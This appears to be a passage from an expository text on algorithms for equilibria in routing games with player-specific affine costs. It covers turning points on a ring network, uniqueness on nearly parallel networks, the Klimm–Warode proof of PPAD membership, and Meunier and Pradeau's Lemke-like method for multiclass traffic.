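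This example uses a ring network from Klimm and Warode's appendix, but with different costs. Four vertices form a circle, and each pair of neighbours is joined by two one-way edges, one in each direction. For each of the eight edges, there is a player who wants to get from its start to its end. The player can take this direct edge or a three-edge detour around the other side of the circle. Each edge is therefore the direct edge of one player and part of the detours of three others.

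Let each player's cost be 12x on its direct edge and x + 56 on each edge of its detour. The same edge then has slope 12 for one player and slope 1 for three others. Each player has demand d. If all the players behave alike, sending y over the detour and d − y over the direct edge, every edge carries (d − y) + 3y = d + 2y. The marginal costs are

- 12(d + 2y) + 12(d − y) = 24d + 12y on the direct edge;
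- 3(d + 2y + 56 + y) = 3d + 9y + 168 on the detour.

There are three kinds of symmetric equilibrium. If y = 0, all players take the direct edge, which is an equilibrium when 24d ≤ 3d + 168, or d ≤ 8. If y = d, all players take the detour, which is an equilibrium when 12d + 168 ≤ 36d, or d ≥ 7. In the third kind, players use both routes and the two marginal costs are equal, which gives y = 56 − 7d. Since this makes y = 0 at d = 8 and y = d at d = 7, the mixed equilibria connect the other two kinds.

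| Routes in use | Flow on the detour | Demand d along the path | Marginal cost of a trip | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | 0 | rises from 0 to 8 | 24d, from 0 to 192 | + |
| Both | 56 − 7d | falls from 8 to 7 | 672 − 60d, from 192 to 252 | − |
| Detour | d | rises from 7 | 12d + 168, from 252 | + |

If each player's full demand is 10, λ rises to 0.8, falls to 0.7, and then rises to 1. The marginal cost of a trip rises throughout.

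Demand falls along the middle piece because players who move flow to the detour add to the load on every edge. If every player moves one unit from the direct edge to the detour, each edge carries two more units in total. The marginal cost of the direct edge rises by 24 because of the extra load and falls by 12 because the player has less of its own flow there, a net rise of 12. The marginal cost of the detour rises by only 9, so the detour becomes more attractive relative to the direct edge even though it carries more flow. To keep the players indifferent, demand has to fall by 1/7 for each unit that they move.

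If the direct edge had a slope below 9 instead of 12, the detour's marginal cost would rise faster than the direct edge's, and demand would never have to fall.

This calculation covers only symmetric profiles. In the full game, all eight players start using their detours at once, which makes the game degenerate. Tiny differences in the constants b would make them start one at a time. The matrix L̂ has 24 rows, three for each player, and its determinant is positive as long as at least one player uses only one route. The determinant becomes negative when the eighth player starts to mix, so λ starts to fall there. It becomes positive again as soon as one player stops using its direct edge, and λ rises from then on.

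### What a turning point means for the players

A computer can follow the path where demand falls, but the players can't, because they don't control how much they have to send. Suppose demand in the ring grows slowly from zero and everybody takes the direct edge. This equilibrium ends at d = 8. Above that demand, the only symmetric equilibrium is for everybody to take the detour, so behaviour has to jump. As some flow moves to the detours, it congests other players' direct edges, which drives more flow onto the detours. The cost per unit rises from 96 to 240, even if demand has grown only slightly.

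If demand then falls again, the detours remain an equilibrium until d = 7, where the players return to the direct edges and the cost per unit drops from 231 to 84. At any demand between 7 and 8, the flow we would expect depends on whether demand was higher or lower before.

The mixed equilibria on the middle piece are unlikely to last in practice, even though no single player can gain by changing its flow. If one player alone moves a little flow to its detour, the detour's marginal cost rises above that of the direct edge, so the player has a reason to move it back. But if all eight players make the same small shift, the detour becomes more attractive than the direct edge, and they have a reason to move even more flow there.

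Turning points also matter when we want one equilibrium for each λ. Klimm and Warode's algorithm records the highest λ for which it has output an equilibrium. When λ falls, the algorithm keeps pivoting but outputs nothing until λ exceeds that value. In the ring with full demand 10, it would output equilibria that use the direct edges up to λ = 0.8 and the detours from there on, so the resulting flow is discontinuous at 0.8. Choosing other equilibria wouldn't avoid a discontinuity, because λ has to fall along the only continuous path from the direct edges to the detours.

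Apart from its output, this algorithm only has to store the current support and the highest λ so far, so it runs in polynomial space even if it passes through exponentially many supports.

### How many equilibria there can be

The ring has one symmetric equilibrium when d is below 7, three when d is between 7 and 8, and one when d is above 8. Klimm and Warode prove that the total number of equilibria in a non-degenerate game is odd except for a set of demands of measure zero. The number of symmetric equilibria in the ring is also odd except at the turning points, d = 7 and d = 8, where two of the three coincide.

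The proof uses the same pairing argument as the proof for matrix games. One end of the main path is the empty network and the other is an equilibrium at full demand. Any further equilibria at full demand are joined in pairs by separate paths, along which λ falls from 1 and later returns to 1. A program that starts at the empty network never reaches these separate paths, so its list of equilibria may be incomplete even if it prints the pieces where λ falls.

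According to Klimm and Warode, a game has exactly one equilibrium for every λ if and only if every support that occurs in some equilibrium has positive orientation. This condition always holds for common costs, but for player-specific costs it is not quick to check, since there may be exponentially many supports to examine.

### When every split is an equilibrium

The costs that Klimm and Warode themselves chose for the ring are 9x + 3 on the direct edge and x + 6 on each edge of the detour. The marginal costs in a symmetric profile are then

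- 18d + 9y + 3 on the direct edge;
- 3d + 9y + 18 on the detour.

The terms with y are equal, so whether the players are indifferent depends only on d. They are indifferent at d = 1, where every split between the two routes is an equilibrium. Each player's full demand is 2, so d = 1 corresponds to λ = 1/2, and the path has a vertical piece there. Along this piece each player's total cost rises from 12 to 27, although their demands stay the same.

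On a vertical piece, det(L̂) is zero. The matrix has rank 23 instead of 24, so the demands no longer determine the potentials. The method keeps λ fixed and moves the potentials in the direction that L̂ maps to zero. In the ring, the potentials at the four vertices along a player's detour go from (0, 7, 14, 21) to (0, 10, 20, 30). The direct edges are then empty and leave the support, and λ can rise again.

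A pivot changes L̂ by a rank-one matrix, so it can lower the rank by at most one. When the path enters such a support from an ordinary one, there is therefore only one line to follow. Klimm and Warode also show that the sign relation holds between the supports before and after the vertical piece. They add a small δ to the diagonal entries of L̂ to make the determinant non-zero, apply the usual relation, and let δ shrink to zero. In their example both neighbouring supports have positive orientation, so λ rises before and after the vertical piece.

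Such a continuum of equilibria requires an exact coincidence between the slopes. With 9.1x + 3 on the direct edge, demand would fall along the middle piece, from d ≈ 0.987 to d ≈ 0.980. With 8.9x + 3, it would rise. Changing the constants b can remove ties between breakpoints but not a vertical piece, because L̂ contains only the slopes. If no equilibrium support has determinant zero, each support allows at most one equilibrium at a given demand, so the number of equilibria is finite.

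### Networks without turning points

Some networks have a unique equilibrium no matter how much the players' costs differ. The simplest consist of parallel edges between one source and one destination. Ariel Orda and colleagues gave a short proof of uniqueness for these in 1993.

Suppose there were two equilibria, and call a player worse off if its marginal cost is higher in the second. Take an edge that carries more flow in the second equilibrium. A player that isn't worse off can't send more over this edge, because its marginal cost there would then be higher. So the increase must come from the worse-off players. On an edge that carries the same flow or less, a worse-off player sends at least as much as before, since otherwise its marginal cost there would be lower. The worse-off players would therefore send more in total in the second equilibrium, which is impossible because their demands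 haven't changed. So no edge carries more flow, and since the total demand is the same, none carries less. With the same load on every edge, a player's marginal costs depend only on its own flow, and its demand then fixes that flow.

Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, determined how far this result extends. They considered networks in which all players share one source and one destination. Each player's marginal cost on an edge must increase with both its own flow and the total flow, as it does for all costs a·x + b with positive a. They proved that the equilibrium is unique for all such players and costs if and only if the network belongs to the class of nearly parallel networks, which Igal Milchtaich had introduced for games with tiny users.

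The most general building block of a nearly parallel network has two vertices, A and B, between the source and the destination. Each has one edge from the source and one to the destination, and any number of edges connect A and B. Nearly parallel networks also include versions with some edges left out, versions with an edge divided into several consecutive ones, and chains of such networks placed end to end. The Braess network is therefore nearly parallel, and path-following never has to lower demand on it, even if the players' slopes differ.

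For networks outside this class, Richman and Shimkin construct games with two equilibria. One of their networks has two direct edges from the source to the destination, two parallel edges from the source to an intermediate vertex, and one edge from that vertex to the destination. Three players have demands of 6, 4 and 4. In one equilibrium, the largest player takes a direct edge, while the other two go through the intermediate vertex and share the last edge. In the other, the largest player goes through the intermediate vertex and the other two take the direct edges.

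In this example the players avoid some edges because their costs there rise steeply. The largest player's cost per unit on the last edge is 6 when the edge carries 6 units, but about 140 when it carries 8. These cost functions contain an exponential term, so the example doesn't show that costs of the form a·x + b can produce several equilibria on the same network. With costs of that form, a nearly parallel network guarantees a unique equilibrium, but this theorem doesn't show whether the network has to be nearly parallel to guarantee it.

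The theorem also assumes that traffic can use every link in both directions. With one-way edges, nearly parallel networks still guarantee uniqueness, but so does at least one other network, an example by Milchtaich that Richman and Shimkin cite. The theorem does not cover the ring, because its players have different sources and destinations.

### A fast algorithm for parallel edges

In *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games*, Harks and Timmermans give the first polynomial-time algorithm for parallel edges with player-specific costs a·x + b. The algorithm first finds the support, then solves linear equations for the exact equilibrium.

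To find the support, the algorithm divides the demands into packets of equal size, as in Harks and Timmermans's method for convex costs. In a packet equilibrium, no player can gain by moving its packets. Harks and Timmermans prove that each player's flow on each edge in a packet equilibrium differs from its flow in the true equilibrium by at most a number of packets that is polynomial in the size of the game. If the packets are small enough, the algorithm can therefore identify the edges each player uses in the true equilibrium.

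How small the packets must be depends on the smallest positive flow that can occur in the true equilibrium. The flows solve linear equations with rational coefficients, so by Cramer's rule each flow is a fraction with a bounded denominator, which gives a lower bound on every positive flow. The algorithm chooses packets small enough that a threshold separates the edges with positive flow in the true equilibrium from the empty ones.

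The packets may have to be exponentially small, so adding them one by one would take too long. The algorithm instead starts with packets larger than any player's demand, when nobody can send anything yet, and repeats these steps:

1. Halve the packet size.
2. Move packets between edges until no player can gain by moving another.
3. Add one packet for each player whose remaining demand is large enough, and let the other players adjust.

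If a demand of 1 requires packets of size 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 100 halvings are enough, while adding the packets one by one would take about 10³⁰ steps. Each round is also fast, because the old packet equilibrium is close to the new one. On the ring, this would fail near d = 8, where a tiny increase in demand moves all the flow to other routes.

The same algorithm finds equilibria in a Cournot oligopoly, a model from economics in which firms decide how much of a product to sell and the price falls as the total supply grows. Harks and Timmermans translate the game with several markets into one on parallel edges that has the same equilibria, provided that prices fall linearly with supply and production costs are quadratic. This works even if firms get different prices in the same market.

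## How the path of supports proves membership in PPAD

The equilibrium path of an atomic splittable game consists of straight segments, one for each support. The sign of det(L̂) determines whether the demand multiplier λ rises or falls along a segment. In a 2020 Symposium on Discrete Algorithms paper, Klimm and Warode used these two facts to prove that finding an equilibrium is in PPAD. Their result holds for all networks and any number of players with costs aᵢ·x + bᵢ, where aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ ≥ 0.

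The states of the PPAD graph are supports, so the proof needs a start support and two fast procedures that find the supports before and after a given one.

The proof shows that a path that starts at the empty network and follows demand has to end at λ = 1. Klimm and Warode mention that the equilibrium conditions can also be written as a linear complementarity problem, which Lemke designed his 1965 method to solve. But it isn't clear that Lemke's method always finishes on the problems that come from general networks.

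### Supports as strings of bits

With m edges and k players, a support is a string of mk bits, one for each edge-player pair, where a bit is 1 if the edge is active for that player. In the example of two companies on parallel edges with costs x and x + 1, where the larger company has twice the demand of the smaller, the string lists the first edge before the second and, within each edge, the smaller company before the larger. Both companies initially use only the first edge (1100). The larger one starts using the second edge at λ = 1/5 (1101), and the smaller one does so at λ = 1/3 (1111).

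Not every string is a state. A state has to meet three conditions:

- some λ between 0 and 1 has an equilibrium with this support;
- L̂ has an inverse;
- each player can reach every vertex from its source along its own active edges.

A program can check all three quickly. A graph search tests reachability, and Gaussian elimination either inverts L̂ or shows that it has no inverse. The sign conditions on the margins then give lower and upper bounds on λ, in addition to 0 and 1. If the largest lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound, the support belongs to no equilibrium.

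Strings that fail a condition become isolated points of the PPAD graph. In the two-company example, 13 of the 16 strings are isolated and the other three form the chain.

### Why players must be able to reach every vertex

Without the third condition, the same equilibrium could belong to several states. For example, suppose one player has a direct edge from s to t and a detour through a vertex v, and all three edges cost x + 1. Up to demand 1/2, the player uses only the direct edge, whose marginal cost at demand d is 2d + 1. Nothing flows through v, so the equilibrium conditions only require the potential of v to lie between 2d and 1.

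Two supports that connect the network fit this flow. Both contain s→t, but one also contains s→v, which gives v the potential 1, while the other contains v→t, which gives v the potential 2d. They describe the same equilibria, and both would be candidates for the start state at zero demand.

They also cause trouble at demand 1/2, where the detour opens and all three edges become active. If a program follows the path backwards from there, the flows on s→v and v→t reach zero at the same moment, because whatever enters v must leave it. Either edge could then leave the support, and no change to the costs can break this tie.

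The reachability condition solves both problems. The player must be able to reach v from s over active edges, so s→v must stay active and v→t must become inactive. On a longer detour, only the last edge may become inactive.

In general, the condition makes each vertex's potential equal to the least marginal cost of reaching it. This follows from the argument that showed every used route to have the least marginal cost, which now applies to every vertex. The flow therefore determines all the potentials, even at vertices that the player doesn't visit.

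Klimm and Warode call such supports shortest-path supports. Their formal definition covers pairs of edges where one is the only way into a part of the network and the other is the only way out. Read literally, it misses some duplicates, because it doesn't cover an unused vertex with two edges in and two out. A direct reachability requirement does what they intended. This requirement assumes that the network has a route from each source to every vertex. If it doesn't, they add edges with constant costs so high that nobody uses them.

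### The start has positive orientation

If there are no ties, the only state that fits the empty network at λ = 0 is the one made up of each player's tree of cheapest routes.

The determinant of this first state is easy to calculate. Let G be the matrix with a row for every player and vertex (except the player's own source) and a column for every player and active edge, with a 1 where the edge ends and a −1 where it begins. Let C be the matrix that turns the potential differences on active edges into flows. Then

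L̂ = G C Gᵀ.

A tree has exactly one edge fewer than it has vertices, so G is square. The determinant of such a matrix for a tree is 1 or −1. It enters det(L̂) twice, once for G and once for Gᵀ, so it cancels and leaves det(C). This is the product, over all edges in use, of the single-edge determinants

1/((κ + 1) × the slopes of the κ active players).

Each factor is positive. For the two companies on the first edge, the formula gives 1/3, in agreement with the determinant found earlier.

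### What happens at the ends of a segment

If a segment ends at some λ strictly between 0 and 1, some player's margin on some edge has reached zero. The pivot changes the bit for that player and edge. The flow at the breakpoint is also valid for the new support, because a margin of zero is allowed whether the player is active or inactive on that edge, and the pivot leaves all other margins at the breakpoint unchanged.

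Adding an edge to the support can't violate the reachability condition, but removing one might cut some vertices off from the source. If it does, that edge was the only active way into that part of the network. Since it no longer carries flow, no flow leaves that part either, so the edge on the far side has also reached zero, and the pivot removes that edge instead. If there are no other kinds of ties, every such end of a segment leads to exactly one neighbouring state.

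### Which neighbour comes next

For the direction, the rule is:

- leave a state with positive orientation at its upper λ and enter it at its lower λ;
- leave a state with negative orientation at its lower λ and enter it at its upper λ.

The successor of a state is the neighbour at the end where the path leaves, and the predecessor is the neighbour at the end where it enters. These procedures form chains only if they are inverse to each other, so if T is the successor of S, then S must be the predecessor of T.

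This follows from the sign relation between neighbouring supports, by which λ reverses exactly when the orientation changes. There are four cases:

| Orientation of S | The path leaves S at | Orientation of T | The shared point in T is |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | its upper end | + | its lower end |
| + | its upper end | − | its upper end |
| − | its lower end | − | its upper end |
| − | its lower end | + | its lower end |

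In every row, the last column gives the end at which the rule enters T. Given T, the predecessor procedure therefore checks this end, where the only neighbouring state is S. Reading the table from right to left shows that the successor of a state's predecessor is the state itself.

A chain can stop only where a segment ends at λ = 0 or λ = 1. The only equilibrium at λ = 0 is the empty network, and its only state is the start. Every other end is a state whose segment reaches λ = 1, where solving the linear equations for that support gives an equilibrium of the full game. Closed loops of equilibria may also exist strictly between λ = 0 and λ = 1, but they have no ends, so they do not affect the argument.

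All these steps take polynomial time. Finding the start requires k shortest-route computations. Finding a neighbour requires inverting a matrix with k(n − 1) rows, where n is the number of vertices, and comparing at most mk candidate values of λ for each end. Finding the orientation requires computing one determinant. By Cramer's rule, the numbers involved are fractions whose numerators and denominators have polynomially many digits, so arithmetic on them also takes polynomial time.

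This last step depends on the form of the costs. With curved costs, an equilibrium may involve irrational numbers, as Bhaskar and Lolakapuri note in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* (2018), in which case no program could output it exactly as fractions. With costs aᵢ·x + bᵢ and rational data, the support is enough to recover an exact equilibrium.

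### The ring with a target demand of 7.5

The ring of eight players shows what the state graph looks like when there are several equilibria. Each player chooses between a direct edge and a three-edge detour, and the costs make the path rise to demand 8, fall to 7, and then rise again. Suppose each player's full demand is 7.5 instead of 10, so that λ = 1 lies between the two turning points.

It is easiest to start with the symmetric profiles and treat each of the three kinds as one state.

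| Routes in use | Range of λ | Orientation | Predecessor | Successor | Detour flow at λ = 1 | Marginal cost of a trip at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | 0 to 1 | + | none (start) | none | 0 | 180 |
| Both | 14/15 to 1 | − | none | detour | 3.5 | 222 |
| Detour | 14/15 to 1 | + | both | none | 7.5 | 258 |

The path from the empty network never leaves its first state, because demand reaches 7.5 while everybody still takes the direct edge. That state is therefore already a solution, and a program should check for this before searching further.

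The other two equilibria are the ends of a second path. It begins at λ = 1 with the mixed equilibrium, where each player sends 3.5 units over the detour. This state has negative orientation, so the path leaves it at the lower end of its demand range, at demand 7, where the direct edges become empty. The next state has positive orientation, so λ rises back to 1, where every player uses only the detour.

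The mixed equilibrium is therefore a source other than the start, which PPAD also accepts as an answer.

This example also reveals a slip in Klimm and Warode's printed definition, which gives a state no successor if the upper end of its segment is at λ = 1, whatever its orientation. The mixed state would then have no successor, although it is still the detour state's predecessor. For a negative state, the test at λ = 1 should apply to the end where the path enters, as in the rule above. With this correction, the rest of the proof works.

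The full game with eight separate players also has three equilibria at demand 7.5, because the equilibrium conditions rule out asymmetric ones. But the second path has more states. If tiny differences in the constants make the players stop using their direct edges one at a time, the path passes through nine: one in which all eight players mix, seven in which some have switched completely, and one in which all have. Only the first has negative orientation. The seven intermediate states all occur within a very narrow range of demands near 7.

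### Why the number of equilibria is odd

Besides giving membership in PPAD, the rule for the direction restricts where chains can begin and stop. Every chain that isn't a loop has a beginning and an end. It can begin at the start, or at λ = 1 in a state with negative orientation, which it leaves towards smaller λ. It can stop only at λ = 1 in a state with positive orientation.

Suppose that every equilibrium at λ = 1 belongs to exactly one state. If N of these states have negative orientation, there are N + 1 chains, including the one from the start, so N + 1 states at λ = 1 have positive orientation. The game therefore has 2N + 1 equilibria, which is an odd number. In the ring at demand 7.5, N is 1.

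As in matrix games, there is one more equilibrium with a positive sign than with a negative one.

The assumption can fail if λ = 1 is a breakpoint. At an ordinary breakpoint, one equilibrium has two supports, so the bookkeeping breaks down, but the result still holds. At a turning point, such as a full demand of 7 or 8 in the ring, two equilibria merge into one.

Such demands are rare. For a given support, each margin is a linear function of the players' demands, so it is zero only on a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space of all demands. For two players, these sets are lines in a plane. There are finitely many supports, so the union of these sets has measure zero. This union is the exception in Klimm and Warode's theorem.

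Another exception is a continuum of equilibria, which can arise only if L̂ has no inverse. In that case L̂ maps the potentials to a set of lower dimension, so a continuum can arise only for a set of demands of measure zero.

### Crossing a continuum

The proof so far assumes that every support on the path has an invertible L̂ and a unique neighbour at each end. Games can violate either assumption, and a proof of PPAD membership has to cover those games too.

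Suppose a pivot leads from a state S to a support S′ whose reduced matrix has no inverse. As before, the two matrices satisfy

L̂′ = L̂ + u qᵀ,

and the ratio of their determinants is 1 + qᵀL̂⁻¹u. Since det(L̂′) is zero, qᵀL̂⁻¹u must be −1. This immediately gives a direction in which the potentials can move without changing anybody's demand, namely z = L̂⁻¹u:

L̂′z = u + u·(qᵀL̂⁻¹u) = u − u = 0.

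The same identity determines λ. Multiplying the equilibrium equation L̂′π = λΔy + d′ from the left by qᵀL̂⁻¹ makes the left side zero. The right side becomes λ times the rate at which the margin was changing in S, plus a constant. This rate isn't zero, because the margin was moving when it reached the breakpoint, so only one value of λ solves the equation.

The successor procedure keeps λ at this value and moves the potentials along z, away from S. Demands stay the same, so the changes in flow form circulations. If no player's flow fell anywhere, some player's flow would rise on every edge of a directed cycle, and so would that player's marginal costs there. This is impossible, because the potential differences around a cycle add up to zero. So some flow must fall, and eventually a margin reaches zero, which ends the movement.

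There the procedure pivots again, to a support S″ with an invertible matrix, and returns S″ as the successor of S. The singular support S′ never becomes a state. Because the sign relation also holds between S and S″, the predecessor procedure goes back across the continuum from S″ to S.

In Klimm and Warode's version of the ring, every split is an equilibrium at λ = 1/2. The direction z raises a player's potentials along the detour by 0, 1, 2 and 3, and moves a third of a unit of flow from the direct edge to the detour. If we again treat the eight players as one, the chain has two states, one with all flow on the direct edge and one with all flow on the detour, and the link between them covers infinitely many equilibria.

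### Breaking ties without computing them

Ties are more common than singular matrices. If two companies each have demand λ and share two parallel edges with costs x and x + 1, both start using the second edge at λ = 1/3, so the support 1100 has two neighbours there, 1110 and 1101.

Klimm and Warode break such ties by slightly changing the constants b. They number the edge-player pairs from 1 to mk and add ε^i to the constant of the i-th pair, where ε is a tiny positive number. In the example with two equal companies, the first company's constants become ε on the first edge and 1 + ε³ on the second, and the second company's become ε² and 1 + ε⁴.

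While both companies use only the first edge, their marginal costs there are 3λ + ε and 3λ + ε². They open the second edge when these costs reach 1 + ε³ and 1 + ε⁴. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the breakpoints would be

- λ = 1/3 − ε/3 + ε³/3 for the first company;
- λ = 1/3 − ε²/3 + ε⁴/3 for the second.

For small ε, the first company moves first. Its move reduces congestion on the first edge and increases it on the second, so the second company doesn't move until λ is about 1/3 + ε/3. The chain therefore goes from 1100 to 1110 to 1111. As ε goes to 0, the segment for 1110 shrinks to the single point λ = 1/3, which is why the original game has a tie there.

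A numerical value of ε would have to be small enough for every support, and there are exponentially many supports. Instead of choosing a value, the procedure compares coefficients, as in the earlier tie-breaking rules. This works because λ depends linearly on the constants b, so each candidate breakpoint in the perturbed game is the original value of λ plus a polynomial in ε. Here the coefficients of ε are −1/3 and 0, so the first company wins the tie.

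This lexicographic comparison uses at most mk coefficients per candidate, so it takes polynomial time. The same comparison selects the start state if a player has several minimum-cost routes in the empty network.

For this to prove anything about the original game, the perturbation must not create false solutions. Klimm and Warode show that, for all sufficiently small ε,

- a support that fits no equilibrium of the original game fits none of the perturbed game;
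- a state without ties keeps the same neighbours;
- a state with ties either disappears or has only one neighbouring state at each end.

Suppose the chain in the perturbed game stops at some support. At λ = 1, all the support's margins have the right sign for every small ε. The margins change continuously with ε, so at ε = 0 each one still has the right sign or is zero. A program can therefore solve the support's linear equations with the original constants to get an exact equilibrium of the original game.

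After the perturbation, the only remaining ties are between edges that one player's flow must cross one after the other, as on the detour through v. The reachability condition already handles these. The perturbation also works if a tie occurs at the far end of a continuum, so it can be combined with the reachability condition. Finding an equilibrium is therefore in PPAD for all games with costs aᵢ·x + bᵢ.

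If the constants b are drawn from a continuous distribution, a tie has probability zero. But in practice the constants are often round numbers, so a program can't ignore ties.

### Little memory, but possibly many steps

PPAD membership concerns a single equilibrium at full demand. The successor procedure also gives the polynomial-space bound for computing an equilibrium at every λ between 0 and 1, because it finds each new support from the current one alone. The output doesn't count towards the memory, since the program writes it piece by piece and never reads it again.

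A small memory doesn't imply a short running time, however. On the nested Braess networks, merely writing down the answer takes exponential time.

With common costs and no ties, the running time is polynomial in the length of the output, because every pivot adds a piece to the output. This guarantee fails if some supports have negative orientation. The program may then make many pivots while λ falls and rises again, without writing anything, so even a short list of equilibria could take a very long time to produce.

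## Traffic in several classes: an artificial variable instead of demand

Traffic planners divide users into classes, such as cars and lorries. A class consists of tiny users with the same source, destination and costs. An edge costs aᵢ·x + bᵢ for class i, where x is the edge's total load from all classes. In a Wardrop equilibrium, each class uses only routes that are cheapest for that class. Dafermos described such a model in 1972 in *The Traffic Assignment Problem for Multiclass-User Transportation Networks*.

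Convex optimisation no longer finds these equilibria in general, and the demand-tracing method for large players doesn't directly apply. The first algorithm with a guarantee for this problem uses an artificial variable instead of demand. A more recent proof of PPAD membership doesn't use path-following.

### Cars and lorries on two roads

Suppose 2 units of cars and 1 unit of lorries travel over two parallel roads. Cars have cost x on both. Lorries have cost 3x on the first road, which is steep, and 2x + 1 on the second.

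On the first road, an extra lorry raises the cost for cars by 1, but an extra car raises the cost for lorries by 3. Because these effects are unequal, the function that Beckmann and colleagues minimised has no counterpart here. *A New Look at the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem* (Marcotte and Wynter, 2004) also describes the problem as nonmonotone in general. With a single class, the changes in flow times the changes in cost never add up to a negative number, but with several classes they can. For example, if 2 units of cars join the first road and 1 unit of lorries leaves it, the load rises by 1 and the sum is 2·1 − 1·3 = −1.

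When both demands are scaled by λ, the cars always keep the two loads equal, at 1.5λ each. The lorries' cost is 4.5λ on the first road and 3λ + 1 on the second, so they take the first road when λ is below 2/3 and the second when it is above. At λ = 2/3 they have to change places with some of the cars. Each road carries 1 unit throughout this exchange, so nobody's cost changes and every intermediate stage is an equilibrium.

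The equilibrium path therefore has a vertical piece at λ = 2/3. For large players, such a piece occurs only when the slopes happen to satisfy an exact relation. Here, the piece survives a small change in the slopes and only moves to a slightly different λ.

The reason is that a tiny user's cost depends only on the total load. If a class is active on an edge, its potentials determine the load, which is

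ρ = (potential difference − b)/a.

If two classes are active, their values of ρ must agree, but the potentials don't determine how much of the load belongs to each class. A large player's marginal cost also depends on its own flow, so the block Laplacian can compute every player's flow from the potentials. The block Laplacian has no direct equivalent for classes of tiny users.

### The equilibrium as a linear complementarity problem

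A linear complementarity problem asks for two lists of non-negative numbers, y and v, that satisfy

My + v = q,

where the matrix M and the vector q are given, and at least one of yᵢ and vᵢ must be zero for every i. Equilibrium conditions fit this pattern well, because an option is either unused or has no excess cost. Each class has a flow on each edge and an excess cost μ, the amount by which the edge's cost exceeds the class's potential difference across it. At an equilibrium,

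- each class's flow meets its demand and balances at every other vertex;
- μ = a·x + b − (π_w − π_v) on each edge from v to w;
- flows and excess costs are non-negative, and at least one of the two is zero for each edge and class.

Apart from the choice in the last condition, everything is linear.

Lemke's 1965 method solves many such problems by adding an artificial variable ω to every equation, so that v = q − My + ω. If y is zero and ω is large, every vᵢ is positive. The method lowers ω until some vᵢ reaches zero, then raises its partner yᵢ. From then on, as in the Lemke–Howson algorithm, each time a variable reaches zero, the method raises that variable's partner. If ω reaches zero, the method has found a solution.

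Lemke's method can also fail. For example, a single pair with v = −1 − y has no solution, because y and v can't both be non-negative. With the artificial variable, v = ω − 1 − y. The method lowers ω to 1, where v reaches zero, and then raises y. To keep v at zero, ω has to rise with y, and no variable ever falls to zero to stop them, so the path follows an infinite ray. This can happen even when a solution exists, so a proof that uses Lemke's method to show that equilibria exist must rule it out.

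### A toll that falls to zero

Lemke's method can't start with zero flow on a traffic network, because every class has to meet its demand. In *A Lemke-like algorithm for the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem*, Meunier and Pradeau (2013) use a different starting point. For each class, they choose a tree of edges that leads from the class's source to every vertex it can reach, and they add an artificial variable ω, which works like a toll, only to the costs of the edges outside the tree.

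If the toll is high enough, all traffic stays on the trees. This starting point is easy to compute because a tree contains only one route to each destination. The algorithm then lowers the toll until some class is just willing to use an edge outside its tree.

In the example, let the first road be the tree for both classes. The algorithm then needs three pivots:

| Toll ω on the second road | Lorries on the second road | Cars on the second road | Next change |
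|---|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 0 | 0 | lorries start to use the second road |
| 8 to 3 | (8 − ω)/5, from 0 to 1 | 0 | the last lorries leave the first road |
| 3 to 1 | 1 | 0 | cars start to use the second road |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | (1 − ω)/2, from 0 to 1/2 | the toll is gone |

At the equilibrium, the first road carries 1.5 units of cars, and the second carries 0.5 units of cars and all the lorries. In this example the toll only falls, but in other networks it may have to rise for a while, like the bonus in a matrix game.

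The algorithm records its position as a basis, the list of variables that may differ from zero. With m edges and k classes, there are mk pairs of a flow and an excess cost. A basis contains mk variables chosen from ω and the members of these pairs, with at most one from each pair. It also contains all the potentials, which never have to leave because they can have either sign. While ω is in the basis, only mk − 1 places remain for the mk pairs, so exactly one pair has no member in the basis. One member of this pair left in the last pivot, and the other enters in the next.

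Ties are common here because many tree edges are not on any route in use and carry no flow. Meunier and Pradeau remove the ties by changing the demands and constants slightly. For example, a tiny part of each class's flow can end at every vertex, so that every vertex receives some flow from the source. The final basis also gives an equilibrium of the original problem.

### Why the path can't run off to infinity

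Meunier and Pradeau (2014) prove in *Computing Solutions of the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem with Affine Cost Functions* that the only infinite ray is the one at the start, where the toll is high and could rise forever without changing any flow. Their proof supposes that there is another. No flow, excess cost or toll can fall along a ray, because any that did would eventually become negative.

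First, the flows can't change. Demands are fixed, so any increase in a class's flow would have to go around a directed cycle. The class uses every edge of this cycle, so the edge costs must equal the differences in the class's potentials, which sum to zero around the cycle. But the extra flow raises these costs, and a rising toll could only raise them further, so their sum can't remain zero.

The potentials can't change either. Tree edges have no toll and constant loads, so their costs are constant. The potential of a vertex is at most the cost of reaching it along the tree, and it can't rise if excess costs can only grow. It also can't fall, because every vertex receives flow over edges with no excess cost, and the costs of these edges can't fall.

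Only the toll remains to be considered. If it rises while all the potentials stay constant, no class can be using an edge with a toll, so all traffic is on the trees, which is where the path starts. If the toll is also constant, nothing changes and there is no ray.

There are finitely many bases and the walk never repeats one, so it must end with a toll of zero. This was the first constructive proof that these equilibria exist, as David Schmeidler's original 1973 proof used a fixed-point theorem. The algorithm also implies that if all demands and cost coefficients are rational, some equilibrium has only rational flows.

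This argument depends little on users being tiny. In an atomic splittable game, extra flow around a cycle raises a player's marginal costs too, and the other steps stay the same. The tree-based method should therefore also terminate on those games. Klimm and Warode left open whether Lemke's method does.

### How fast it is

Meunier and Pradeau tested their algorithm on an ordinary laptop of the time, using square grids with a road in each direction between neighbouring vertices. They drew the slopes at random between 1 and 10 and the constants between 0 and 100, and averaged the results over five instances of each size. Besides the pivots, each run requires two matrix inversions, one before the walk and one after it.

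| Classes | Grid | Edges | Pivots | Time for pivots (s) | Time for both inversions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 8 | 224 | 129 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 × 8 | 224 | 249 | 5.4 | 50 |
| 10 | 8 × 8 | 224 | 638 | 87 | 770 |
| 50 | 4 × 4 | 48 | 636 | 105 | 1,022 |

On the 8 × 8 grid, the number of pivots grows almost in proportion to the number of classes, at slightly more than 60 per class. Most of the running time goes into the inversions, which Meunier and Pradeau had not optimised. The results are encouraging, but the experiments used small grids and random costs, so they don't rule out much longer paths on specially constructed networks.

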